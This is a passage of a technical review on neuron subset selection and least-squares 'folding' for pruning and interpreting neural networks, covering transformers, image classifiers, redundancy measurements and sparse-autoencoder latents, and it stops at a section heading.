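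The error that reaches the next layer is $(A - A_S T)W$, so each dropped neuron's reconstruction error is multiplied by its outgoing weights. Some selection criteria take these weights into account. *RCPU* (2025) writes the original output as a part from the kept neurons plus a part from the dropped ones. Plain pruning loses all of the second part, while folding recovers as much of it as the kept neurons can linearly predict.

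The nonlinear function causes no problem because $T$ is applied after it. Each kept column is an existing neuron, so we can delete the other neurons' incoming weights without any approximation, then multiply $T$ into the outgoing weights, which act linearly. We could not move $T$ through a ReLU to the incoming side, since the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, these neurons sit inside the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An MLP widens each token's vector, applies the nonlinearity and narrows the result. A gated MLP has two widening matrices and one narrowing matrix, and dropping a neuron deletes its weights from all three (*COEC*, 2026). Each neuron of Llama-3.1-8B has $3 \times 4{,}096$ weights, so dropping half of a layer's 14,336 neurons removes 88 million weights.

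We don't even need the full activation matrix to do this. With $C = A^\top A$, the table of dot products between neurons, the folded weights are

$$TW = (C_{SS})^{-1}\, C_{S,:}\, W,$$

which is the formula in *FLAT-LLM* (2025), where it goes by the name of Nyström reconstruction. $C$ has about 205 million entries for a layer of this width, however many tokens we run, so we can add up the dot products batch by batch and throw the activations away. *COEC* finds 128 sequences of text sufficient for its own version of the correction.

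With so little text, ordinary least squares may fit noise in the sample. *RCPU* describes one remedy, ridge regression with a penalty for moving the new weights away from the old ones. With a penalty of zero, this is ordinary least squares, and with a very heavy penalty, it amounts to deleting the neurons without any folding.

### Why the residual stream is different

A transformer also has a vector for each token, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole network. Every attention block and every MLP computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 coordinates. We can record them in a table at any layer and run column subset selection on it, but deleting a coordinate is difficult.

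Write $x_\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what the layer computes, so that

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Suppose that at layer 10, coordinate 7 is almost exactly twice coordinate 8. We can fold this relation into the matrices that read the stream at layer 10. But the $x_\ell$ term in the equation also carries coordinate 7 forward to later layers. Layer 10 adds to both coordinates, so the factor of two may no longer hold afterward, and that path has no weight matrix into which we could fold a new relation. Since earlier layers write to coordinate 7 and later layers read it, we can't remove it at layer 10 alone.

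We could remove the same coordinates from the residual stream at every layer. We could still use a different reconstruction of the missing coordinates for each matrix that reads the stream, but the same set of kept coordinates would have to work at every depth. Normalisation also complicates this, because transformers rescale the stream by its overall length before each block reads it, and that length depends on the coordinates we dropped.

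The alternative is to put a matrix on the residual path, as SliceGPT does, a method described by Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) in *STAT*. SliceGPT applies PCA to the residual stream. This works because rotation preserves the stream's length, so rotating before or after normalisation gives the same result. But the best directions differ from layer to layer, so SliceGPT inserts an extra matrix in each layer to convert between them. These matrices add parameters, so the model gets smaller only after it has lost enough width to offset them.

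### Folding in image classifiers

*Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (Shah, Olivier and Raj, 2020) first predicts each neuron from all the others. Let $P$ be the inverse of the matrix of average products of pairs of neurons' activations. The best coefficient for neuron $j$ in predicting neuron $l$ is $-P_{lj}/P_{ll}$, and the mean squared error is $1/P_{ll}$, so inverting one matrix is enough to rank all the neurons in the layer by redundancy.

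The ranking can mislead when we remove several neurons at once. If two neurons are nearly identical, each is highly predictable from the other, so both rank near the top, but we can safely drop only one. If we drop both, their recipes are circular, since each uses the other. Shah and colleagues solve the dropped neurons' recipes as simultaneous equations, which expresses each dropped neuron in terms of kept neurons only. With exact coefficients, the solution is the same $T$ that least squares gives. The equations have no unique solution if the dropped neurons include two exact copies with no other relative in the layer.

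Shrinking one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, by a quarter fifteen times in a row reduced it to about 1% of its original size. With folding, the input to the next layer changed by only 2% on a random sample of inputs. This layer was highly redundant, but the result is little evidence about redundancy in the whole network.

Their main experiment alternates pruning with fine-tuning (further training), in which the pruned network learns to imitate the original. They aimed to stay within about five percentage points of the original accuracy and compared runs with and without folding. They also varied the order, either shrinking one layer as far as possible before moving to the next or pruning each layer by one step in turn. The table gives the percentage of the network's parameters each run removed.

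| Network and images | One layer at a time, no folding | One layer at a time, folding | Layers in turn, no folding | Layers in turn, folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 97.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| AlexNet, Caltech-256 | 37.3 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 91.0 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| VGG-16, Caltech-256 | 46.5 | 65.1 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

Folding helped a lot in three of the eight comparisons, but in none where the layers were pruned in turn. I suspect this is because a network fine-tuned for many epochs after each cut can find good outgoing weights without least squares. Folding should help most when the network isn't trained afterwards, which is also the case from which we learn most about the original layer.

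Chee and colleagues designed their method for that case. They work from the first layer to the last, using pivoted QR to compute an interpolative decomposition of each. From each weight matrix, they remove the columns for the neurons dropped from that layer, and they multiply the matrix by the $T$ of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the neurons are channels, each of which applies one small filter at every position in the image. The same algebra works if each position is treated as another row of the table.

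They point out that accuracy is a poor test of whether a small network resembles the large one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they halved the arithmetic operations in VGG-16. Their method reached 93.3% accuracy, and removing the channels with the smallest weights and retraining reached 93.6%. But the network pruned with their method gave the same label as the original on 97.3% of test images, while the retrained network did so on 93.2%. That is barely more than the 93.0% agreement between the original and a full-size network trained separately from scratch.

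The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the 97.3% came after 60 epochs of fine-tuning and the 93.2% after 200, and a network can drift further with more training. However, interpolative decomposition combined with a second compression method still gave 95.9% agreement without any global fine-tuning, so most of the resemblance doesn't depend on the training.

They also left one of the ten classes out of the images used for pruning. The folded network, again at half the operations, lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the missing class. The magnitude-pruned network lost almost all of its accuracy on that class, and fine-tuning on the other nine did not restore it. So the linear relations between channels mostly held for a class that was not used to estimate them, though photographs of different kinds of objects have a lot in common.

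For a network with a single hidden layer, Chee and colleagues prove that the pruned network's root-mean-square error is at most the original network's error plus the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. Their bound on this difference has one term for the reconstruction error on the sample and another for sampling. The sampling term shrinks as the sample grows but increases with $(1 + \|T\|)^2$, where $T$ contains the coefficients, so large coefficients weaken the guarantee for new inputs even when they fit the sample perfectly. Chee and colleagues believe the sampling term is probably loose.

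### Folding in transformers

Flynn and colleagues extended the method to transformers, where they remove attention heads as well as MLP neurons. The method works unchanged for the neurons. An attention block runs several heads in parallel, each of which copies information between tokens in its own way. The block then joins the heads' outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which can be adjusted to correct for the removed heads.

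An attention head has many output coordinates, so selecting single columns would not remove whole heads. Flynn and colleagues instead stack all of a head's outputs on the sample into one column and use pivoted QR to choose among the heads' columns. Rebuilding the dropped heads from these columns would be crude, because each pair of kept and dropped heads gets only one coefficient, and the third coordinate of a dropped head could be estimated only from the third coordinates of the kept ones. They therefore run a second regression that rebuilds every coordinate of the dropped heads from all the coordinates of the kept ones. In their tests on BERT, an older language model, accuracy depended on both steps. The selection step still seems vulnerable to me, because two heads that carry the same information in a different order of coordinates would look unrelated.

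For Llama-2 7B, STAT used 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The usual score is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the actual next token and is 1 for perfect prediction. The original model scored 5.12. Cutting it from 6.74 to 6.30 billion parameters with STAT raised perplexity to 5.62, and cutting it to 5.87 billion raised perplexity to 6.43. SliceGPT scored 6.25 at 6.11 billion. The best method in the comparison, LLM Surgeon, scored 6.18 at roughly 5.39 billion, but it uses gradients and took 17 hours on four large GPUs, while STAT took two and a half hours on one smaller GPU.

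These 2024 results come from a model that is now several generations old, and they are mainly useful as a measure of redundancy. Removing 13% of the parameters raised perplexity by a quarter. The reductions in the image classifiers were far larger, at 99%, but those models were fine-tuned and had much easier tasks.

The recipe itself is still in use. *GS-MoE* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP consists of many smaller ones (the experts) and each token passes through only a few. It scores neuron $i$ of an expert by

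$$q_i = \left[C(C + \eta I)^{-1}\right]_{ii},$$

where $C$ is built from that expert's activations and $\eta$ is a small positive number. This is a softened version of the leverage score, which gives directions less and less weight as their variance falls below $\eta$ instead of cutting them off after the top $k$. The method then keeps the selected neurons and solves for new outgoing weights in closed form, without training.

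### How errors add up across layers

Folding rebuilds one layer approximately. When we also prune the next layer, it receives slightly wrong inputs and adds its own error. Chau and colleagues, who want to prove properties of networks, bound the total error.

Let $\delta_\ell$ be the error already present in the activations of layer $\ell$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in rebuilding any dropped neuron when the earlier layers are intact. Let $\|W\|$ measure the size of the weights, $\eta$ the extra outgoing weight that folding puts on the kept neurons, and $\lambda$ the steepness of the nonlinear function (1 for a ReLU). Then

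$$\delta_{\ell+1} \leq \underbrace{\lambda(\|W\| + \eta)}_{a}\,\delta_\ell + \underbrace{\lambda\|W\|\epsilon}_{b}.$$

Each layer multiplies the inherited error by up to $a$ and adds up to $b$. For a network with $L$ layers, counting the input and output, the final error is at most

$$b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{L-2}) = b\,\frac{1 - a^{L-1}}{1 - a}.$$

With six layers, the bound is about $1.9b$ for $a = 0.5$, $31b$ for $a = 2$, and $11{,}111b$ for $a = 10$. It assumes that every error points in the direction the next layer amplifies most. Chau and colleagues found that the actual errors were much smaller, and they describe the bound as not yet very practical. It is also hard to use for verification, because it applies only to inputs on which no error exceeds $\epsilon$, and measuring $\epsilon$ on a sample of images doesn't establish this for every image in a region.

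In small networks trained on handwritten digits, with at least 400 neurons per layer, the method removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. An earlier method that merges neurons with similar incoming weights removed 55%.

Chau and colleagues can also undo a replacement. They record how much weight each dropped neuron passed to the kept ones, so they can subtract that weight and put the neuron back. The restored neuron's incoming weights also need adjusting, because the layer before it may have changed since it was dropped. They halved several networks, collected 1,000 images that the small version labelled differently from the original, and restored neurons until the labels matched. When they tried every dropped neuron and restored the most helpful one at each step, the median image needed only one or two. The neurons needed could differ from image to image.

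Transformers are much deeper, and the residual stream carries any error forward to all later layers unless something cancels it. The evidence on whether the error grows is mixed. *SlimGPT* (2024) pruned only the first layer of LLaMA-7B, by 25%, 50% or 75%, and followed the error through the later MLPs. It reports that errors accumulate, so it prunes early layers more lightly than later ones. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a "reconstruction error explosion" and proves that a larger error in one layer raises the lower bound on the next layer's error, though the next layer's error itself doesn't have to rise.

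*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) disturbed one layer at a time and reported the opposite tendency, with later layers absorbing part of the error. It measured the error relative to the size of the original activations. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so part of the apparent absorption may come from dividing by a larger number.

The two findings are compatible if layers differ. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) splits the final error in a way that allows for this:

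$$\text{final error} \approx \sum_j \Phi_j \Delta_j.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the error that pruning layer $j$ adds, and $\Phi_j$ describes how the rest of the network amplifies or shrinks that error on the way to the output. The paper finds that $\Delta_j$ is nearly the same whether we measure it on the original inputs or the disturbed ones, so we can study the layers separately. The experiments remove whole experts, and the approximation may be worse for other kinds of pruning.

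Anyone who prunes several layers has to choose which activations to use when fitting $T$. Chee and colleagues use those of the original network. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Lanaguage Models* (2025) also prunes each layer on the original model's inputs, so that each layer absorbs the effect of its own pruning. Flynn and colleagues found it better for deep models to run the sample through the partly pruned network and fit its kept activations $\tilde{A}_S$ to the original targets:

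$$T = (\tilde{A}_S^\top \tilde{A}_S)^{-1} \tilde{A}_S^\top A.$$

If earlier pruning has left every kept neuron 20% too weak, a coefficient of 2.5 becomes 3.125 and cancels the damage.

Accounting for errors from earlier layers when rebuilding later ones can make a very large difference. *Týr-the-Pruner* (2025) reports a perplexity of 58 on Llama-3.1-8B when later layers are rebuilt this way and 538 when they are not, though even 58 means the model is badly damaged. *LACE-SVD* (2026), which compresses weight matrices rather than selecting neurons, corrects for inherited errors with an adjustable strength and keeps the correction only if it brings the layer's output closer to that of the original layer.

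Fitting to the disturbed activations looks like the better choice for compressing deep networks, but it makes the coefficients harder to interpret. The coefficient of 3.125 reflects both a relationship in the original layer (the neuron is about 2.5 times another one) and a correction for damage elsewhere. Coefficients fitted on the original activations are better for understanding how the neurons are related.

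### Choosing rows and columns of the weights instead

CUR decomposition sounds very similar but selects from a different table, the weight matrix $W$. It approximates $W$ as $CUR$, where $C$ now contains some of the columns of $W$, $R$ contains some of its rows, and $U$ is a small matrix that links them. Given $C$ and $R$, the best choice is $U = C^{+}WR^{+}$, where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for non-square matrices.

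Park and Moon (2025), in *CURing Large Models*, apply this to the query and key matrices in attention and to the gate matrix in the MLP. They choose rows and columns by the size of the weights multiplied by the size of the incoming activations, so the choice depends partly on the data, but they fit $U$ to the weights alone. With 256 rows and columns, a gate matrix of Llama-3.1-8B shrinks from 58.7 million numbers to 4.8 million. Because $CUR$ has the same shape as $W$, the method is easy to apply and needs no changes to the surrounding layers or the residual stream. However, the MLP still has all 14,336 neurons, and the method gives no small set from which to rebuild the others.

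Neurons can have redundant weights without having redundant activations, and vice versa. Suppose three ReLU neurons have incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third set of weights is the sum of the other two, but on the input (1, −1) the activations are 1, 0 and 0, so the third activation is not the sum of the others. Conversely, if the two input coordinates are always equal, the first two neurons have identical activations despite having unrelated weights.

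Chau and colleagues compared methods based on activations with methods based on weights on a small digit classifier, using linear combinations of neurons rather than CUR. The activation-based methods kept higher accuracy. The advantage of using weights is that a relation between them holds for every input, while a relation between activations may hold only on inputs like those in the sample.

Park and Moon's method compressed ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B in just 129 seconds, reducing the model from 8.03 to 7.32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 67.3% to 64.9%. But the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rising from 23.8 to 77.3.

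After 2,000 steps of training to imitate the original model, the compressed model had a perplexity of 17.6 on C4, lower than the original's. On Wikipedia text its perplexity fell to 98, compared with 566 for the original. A score of 566 is very strange for an intact model, since the older Llama-2 7B scored 5.12 on the same collection in Flynn and colleagues' tests. Park and Moon capped the context at 128 tokens, which may account for part of the difference. Because the compressed model beat the original, it must have learned something during the extra training, so its final scores don't measure how much the chosen rows and columns preserved.

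## How few neurons are enough, and does it matter which ones?

Because no set of $k$ neurons can beat PCA with $k$ directions, we can put a lower limit on the size of a reconstructing set before choosing a single neuron. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_p$ be the layer's variances along its principal directions. To explain 90% of the variance, we need at least the smallest $k$ for which

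$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_p} \geq 0.9.$$

If that takes 300 directions, no set of 299 neurons will do, whichever algorithm picks them.

The limit depends on how fast the variances fall. Take a layer of 14,336 neurons. If the $j$-th variance is proportional to $1/j^2$, six directions explain 90% of the total and about 60 explain 99%. If it is proportional to $1/j$, 90% takes about 5,200 directions and 99% takes about 13,000. In the second case, no small set of neurons can reconstruct the layer with a linear decoder.

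PCA gives only a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. We have to measure how many are enough, and researchers have done this in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### Measurements of redundancy

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, report that 85% of the neurons in BERT are redundant. By "neurons" they mean the coordinates of the vectors that the layers output, 9,984 across the whole network. They recorded the neurons' values on about 44,000 tokens and computed the correlation between every pair. They then clustered the neurons, using one minus the absolute correlation as the distance, and kept one random neuron from each cluster. On language tasks such as labelling parts of speech, simple classifiers trained on the kept neurons did as well on average as classifiers trained on all the neurons. In XLNet, a similar model,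 they could drop 92% of the neurons.

These figures come from testing accuracy on the tasks, so they don't show how well the kept neurons reconstruct the others. At the threshold behind the 85%, two clusters could merge if the average absolute correlation between their members was only 0.3. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 to another explains 9% of its variance. The roughly 1,500 kept neurons may explain much more together than any one of them does alone.

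Pooling the layers also makes the figure hard to apply to any single layer. At a stricter threshold, about 95% of the clusters contained neurons from only one layer or from adjacent layers. Some of this overlap probably arises because the residual stream carries each coordinate forward from one layer to the next.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, looked at single layers, mostly the last one before the output in image classifiers. They chose neurons at random and compared them with the whole layer by centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $Z$ and $Y$ are two centred activation tables for the same inputs,

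$$\text{CKA}(Z, Y) = \frac{\|Z^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|Z^\top Z\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that produce similar activations in one set of neurons also do so in the other. In a ResNet50 classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, a random 10% of the layer's 2,048 neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the whole layer. The ordinary version needed a larger fraction to reach the same similarity.

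A CKA of 0.9 is a much weaker result than explaining 90% of the variance, because CKA gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance. For example, suppose a layer has 21 uncorrelated neurons, one with a variance of 10 and the others with a variance of 1 each. Keeping only the first gives a CKA of $100/(10\sqrt{120})$, or about 0.91, although that neuron explains just a third of the total variance and none of the variance in the other twenty.

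Nanda and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the random subsets, and found that the number of neurons needed depended heavily on the task. To keep 90% of the whole layer's accuracy, the ordinary ResNet50 needed 10% of its neurons for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 50% for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and 80% for 102 kinds of flower. CKA barely differed between the datasets, so nobody could have used it to predict that the flowers would need so many more neurons. When accuracy fell, it fell mostly in a few classes.

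The most direct evidence on reconstruction comes from Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They took random "chunks" of the last hidden layer and fitted the whole layer to each chunk by regression, with a negligible penalty on the coefficients. Their score is variance explained, which came close to 1 at roughly these sizes:

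| Task | Neurons in the layer | Random neurons needed | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | 50 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 20% |

Doimo and colleagues also examined the errors in the fit. With small chunks, the errors for different neurons were correlated, which means the chunk had missed something many neurons share. Above the sizes in the table, the correlation fell to almost nothing, and the remaining error looked like independent noise in each neuron. Any two large chunks were then interchangeable, and the researchers call them clones.

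Clones appeared only under certain conditions. The network had to be wide, it had to fit its training images perfectly, and its training had to include weight decay (a penalty on large weights). On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, even a ResNet50 with 8,192 neurons in the last layer made errors on about 8% of its training images. There, a chunk of 4,096 neurons did not capture all the relevant variation.

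This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who found plenty of redundancy in networks trained on ImageNet. I think the results differ because the tests did. A subset can keep 90% of the accuracy on ten easy classes while missing much of what the layer represents about a thousand classes. Errors that remain correlated across neurons reveal such gaps, which accuracy on a simpler task may miss.

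Neither group studied the wide MLP layers of a language model. Language models generally don't predict their training text perfectly, so if the condition on training error also applies to them, their layers should resemble the ImageNet case more than the small networks in the table.

### Does careful selection beat random choice?

In some layers, careful selection doesn't help because every set of neurons of a given size reconstructs the rest equally well. Suppose every neuron carries the same signal, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. One kept neuron explains 83% of the variance of each discarded neuron, and ten explain 90.0%. Keeping more can't raise this above 90.9%, because the remaining variance is the discarded neuron's own noise.

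Suppose one neuron in a layer of 14,336 carries a signal that appears nowhere else. A random set of 500 neurons has a 3.5% chance of including it, while an algorithm that selects neurons to explain the remaining variance will pick it early if the signal is strong. The benefit of selection therefore depends on how unevenly information is spread across the layer's neurons.

Nanda and colleagues have indirect evidence on whether the choice of neurons matters. When $k$ was above about 20% of the layer, classifiers trained on $k$ random neurons did about as well as classifiers trained on the top $k$ principal directions, so choosing neurons for their variance could hardly have improved the result. Below 20%, the random neurons did worse, so choosing neurons more carefully might have helped.

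Two studies from 2026 compare how well selected and random neurons in language models predict hallucination, meaning a factually wrong answer. Both measure this with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models of seven or eight billion parameters answering medical questions. They recorded the gate activations of one MLP layer, at the last token of the prompt in the main experiments. They ranked the neurons by how well each one alone separated right from wrong answers, then trained a linear classifier on the top $k$. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly when $k$ was below about 50, and by about 300 the two performed equally well.

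The table gives the AUROC of the best detector, 500 random neurons and the whole layer. I added the last column, which shows the score of a detector based only on which dataset a question comes from. I calculated it from the number of right and wrong answers in each of the four datasets.

| Model | Best detector | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
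| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

The whole layer does worse than 500 of its neurons, presumably because a classifier with 11,000 or 14,000 inputs fits more noise. The last column is more troubling. The models were rarely wrong on one set of machine-generated yes-or-no questions, but all except Llama were wrong on most of the exam questions. A detector can therefore score well by recognising the type of question, and this accounts for nearly all of PMC-LLaMA's score. We would expect many neurons to reflect a property as obvious as question type, so random neurons may do well here for a reason that has little to do with hallucination. Llama's result is harder to explain this way.

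In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) avoid this problem by testing on one dataset at a time. They chose neurons from all layers of three models using one collection of factual questions, then trained and tested detectors on two others. For each set size from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets, each matching the selected set's number of neurons in every layer.

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average for randomly chosen neurons at every model and budget, with the widest margin at the smallest budgets. With only 16 selected neurons, the detector did better than a linear detector that used the whole residual stream at the last layer. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the selected neurons did better only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and showed no advantage in Qwen.

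With several thousand neurons, random choice did slightly better than selection. On the collection used for selection, random neurons from anywhere in the network averaged 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 in the three models, against 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for the selected ones. This is probably because Derogar Odolou and colleagues score each neuron separately, so their top few thousand, which come mostly from the later layers, may repeat the same information many times.

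Vankadaru and colleagues also score neurons separately, so neither study tests algorithms that account for overlap between neurons, such as pivoted QR or volume sampling. Those algorithms might keep an advantage over random choice at larger budgets, as Grigori and Xue's results for independent sampling suggest.

Detecting one property is also much easier than reconstructing a layer. A few hundred random neurons may contain enough information to predict whether an answer will be wrong and still miss most of what the layer computes. The two studies support using random subsets as a baseline that every selected set should beat, but they don't show that random subsets are good enough for reconstruction.

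### Are the chosen neurons the important ones?

If each of the 100 groups of identical neurons in the earlier example has ten members, there are $10^{100}$ sets with one neuron from each group, all equally good. Two of these sets picked at random share, on average, ten of their 100 neurons. An algorithm that returns one of them has made an arbitrary choice within every group. In a real layer the copies aren't exact, so small chance differences in the sample determine which copy the algorithm picks.

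A selected neuron in this layer matters no more to the network than the nine that the algorithm did not select. If all ten have similar outgoing weights, ablating the selected one removes only a tenth of the group's output to later layers. The selected set can be used to reconstruct the rest of the layer, but finding out which neurons the network relies on requires a different experiment.

Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activations of neurons that ranked high as predictors while the model answered, and did the same with random neurons. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for the random ones, a difference small enough to be chance. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted changes over the controls, so ranking high as a predictor did not make a neuron a good place to intervene.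 However, some of the tests included too few wrong answers to detect a modest effect, and the changes were confined to one layer.

They also compared the top 50 neurons at different token positions. In every model, the sets shared the equivalent of about three neurons or fewer, yet the activations of the top 500 at the different positions had a CKA between 0.86 and 0.95. They conclude that the model keeps a similar representation while using different neurons. That may be right, but one or two large shared directions can also produce a CKA this high, as the example of the 21 neurons showed. The type of question could well be one of those directions.

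What stays fixed when the set changes is roughly the span of the kept columns. Researchers who want to make claims about individual neurons need some way to tell the replaceable ones from the rest. (Sparse-autoencoder latents raise a similar problem, because they can differ from one training run to the next.)

We can test whether a neuron is replaceable by predicting it from all the other neurons in the layer. Let $v_j$ be the error left when we do this for neuron $j$. Shah and colleagues obtain this error for every neuron from a single matrix inverse. A set that leaves out neuron $j$ has to predict it from only some of the others, so its total error is at least $v_j$. Every set with a total error below $v_j$ must therefore contain neuron $j$, whatever algorithm produced the set. In the layer of identical groups, $v_j$ is zero for every neuron, so none is indispensable.

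For the remaining neurons, we can rerun the selection on different samples of text and count how often each one appears. A neuron that appears every time is at least a stable choice. One that appears in a tenth of the runs probably has close substitutes, so an explanation of the layer should describe the neuron and its substitutes as a group.

### Near-duplicates in GPT-2

Exact copies are rare in real networks, but near-copies are not. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found them while looking for neurons that appear in every training run. They correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens across five models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting points. A neuron counted as universal if it had close matches in the other four models, with an average correlation at least 0.5 above what random mixtures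 of neurons gave.

In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small model. Most neurons have no such counterpart in other training runs, so a small set of neurons that reconstructs a layer in one run would probably not carry over, neuron by neuron, to another.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret, and many had near-duplicates within the same model. A typical one activates almost only on one word, and several neurons may respond to the same word. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons for the marker that opens a text. This duplication looks wasteful, since one neuron with larger outgoing weights could do the same job as two.

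They suggest several explanations for the duplicate neurons. Weight decay penalizes one large weight more than the same weight spread over several neurons, and dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, might encourage spare copies. Some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training. The neurons may also form an ensemble, in which each detects the same thing with different errors and their average is more accurate. This resembles the clones that Doimo and colleagues describe. The neurons may also respond alike to common inputs but have different secondary roles on rare ones.

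Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates. They take this as support for the last two explanations, but they did not test either directly. In some examples, though, neurons that respond to the same word respond differently depending on whether it stands alone or is part of a longer word.

Which of the two explanations is right matters a great deal for subset selection. Dropping one neuron from an ensemble loses only a little accuracy, but if the neurons have different rare roles, dropping one loses a role, and the reconstruction error may hardly increase. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on the same 1% of tokens, and the second also has an activation of 1 on one other token in every 100,000. If we keep only the first, we still explain 99.9% of the second neuron's squared activation, but the missing 0.1% contains everything the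 second does alone.

A sample of 44,000 tokens, like the one Dalvi and colleagues used, would probably contain no instance of the rare role. The two neurons would then be identical in the table, so no algorithm could tell them apart.

### Neurons or combinations of neurons?

If the choice of individual neurons in a set is partly arbitrary, it may be better to describe a layer by combinations of neurons. PCA gives the most complete description of this kind for a given $k$, but a more complete description is not always easier to interpret.

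In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built a layer of 28 filters that detect striped patterns and differ in only three ways: the spacing of the stripes, their angle, and the order of light and dark. They then used several methods to find directions in the layer, and generated images along each direction to see whether the three properties appeared.

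PCA recovered spacing and light–dark order but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible, recovered all three. In the first layer of a real image classifier, ICA with 16 components found all seven expected properties, and PCA found five. The researchers acknowledge that the test is weak because they judged the images by eye and knew what they were looking for.

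The standard form of ICA starts from the leading principal directions and chooses new axes within their span, so it has the same reconstruction error as PCA with the same number of components. We can use reconstruction error to measure how much of the layer a set of directions covers, but not to decide which axes within their span are worth naming.

Both methods usually give dense combinations, in which every neuron has some weight. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for sparse ones in the MLP layers of language models. With one row per input, as in the tables above, they approximate

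$$A \approx YZ,$$

where each of the $k$ rows of $Z$ is a combination of neurons, and $Y$ says how strongly each combination is present on each input. No entry of $Y$ may be negative, so combinations can add up but never subtract from each other. This is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. During the fitting, they set all but the largest weights in each combination to zero. Each combination then comes with a short list of neurons and, from $Y$, a list of the tokens on which it is strongest.

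Dey and colleagues had tried a stricter version of this method that also barred negative weights from the combinations, and it recovered none of the three stripe properties. Shafran and colleagues had better results with the relaxed version. They asked a language model to describe each combination from the texts that activate it most, then checked whether new texts on that theme activated it more than neutral ones. More than three quarters of the combinations passed, a rate comparable to that of published sparse autoencoders. Amplifying a combination steered the model's writing towards its theme better than amplifying the autoencoders' latents did. Another language model scored the writing, and its scores agreed well with human scores on 50 examples.

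A study of weekdays in GPT-2 shows that a list of single neurons can hide which neurons are shared between related concepts and which are specific to one. The combinations for Monday to Sunday share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days.

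A selection algorithm might well keep a few of the core neurons, because they help to predict many others, and drop the ones for Thursday. Someone who examined a kept neuron would see it respond to every day of the week and would not learn how the network tells the days apart. The combinations show both parts of the mechanism, but they don't reduce the number of neurons to run, since a hundred combinations of 143 neurons each could together include almost every neuron in a layer of 14,336.

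The combinations are subject to the same limit as any other set of $k$ directions. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 in these tests and left larger numbers to future work. In the hypothetical layer whose variances fall as $1/j$, no 400 directions could explain more than 65% of the variance.

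## What changes when the candidates are sparse-autoencoder latents?

An SAE's dictionary usually has far more latents than the layer has coordinates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream, which has 768 coordinates. Any 768 linearly independent decoder directions span the whole space, so we can write every activation vector as an exact linear combination of them. Two disjoint sets of 768 latents can both do this, so their spans can't help us choose between them.

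The exact coefficients, however, depend on the whole activation vector, and generally none of them is zero. A selected latent supplies only its own activation, which is zero on most inputs. Each latent therefore provides both a direction and a column of activations, and what changes in the selection problem depends on how we use them.

### Three selection problems

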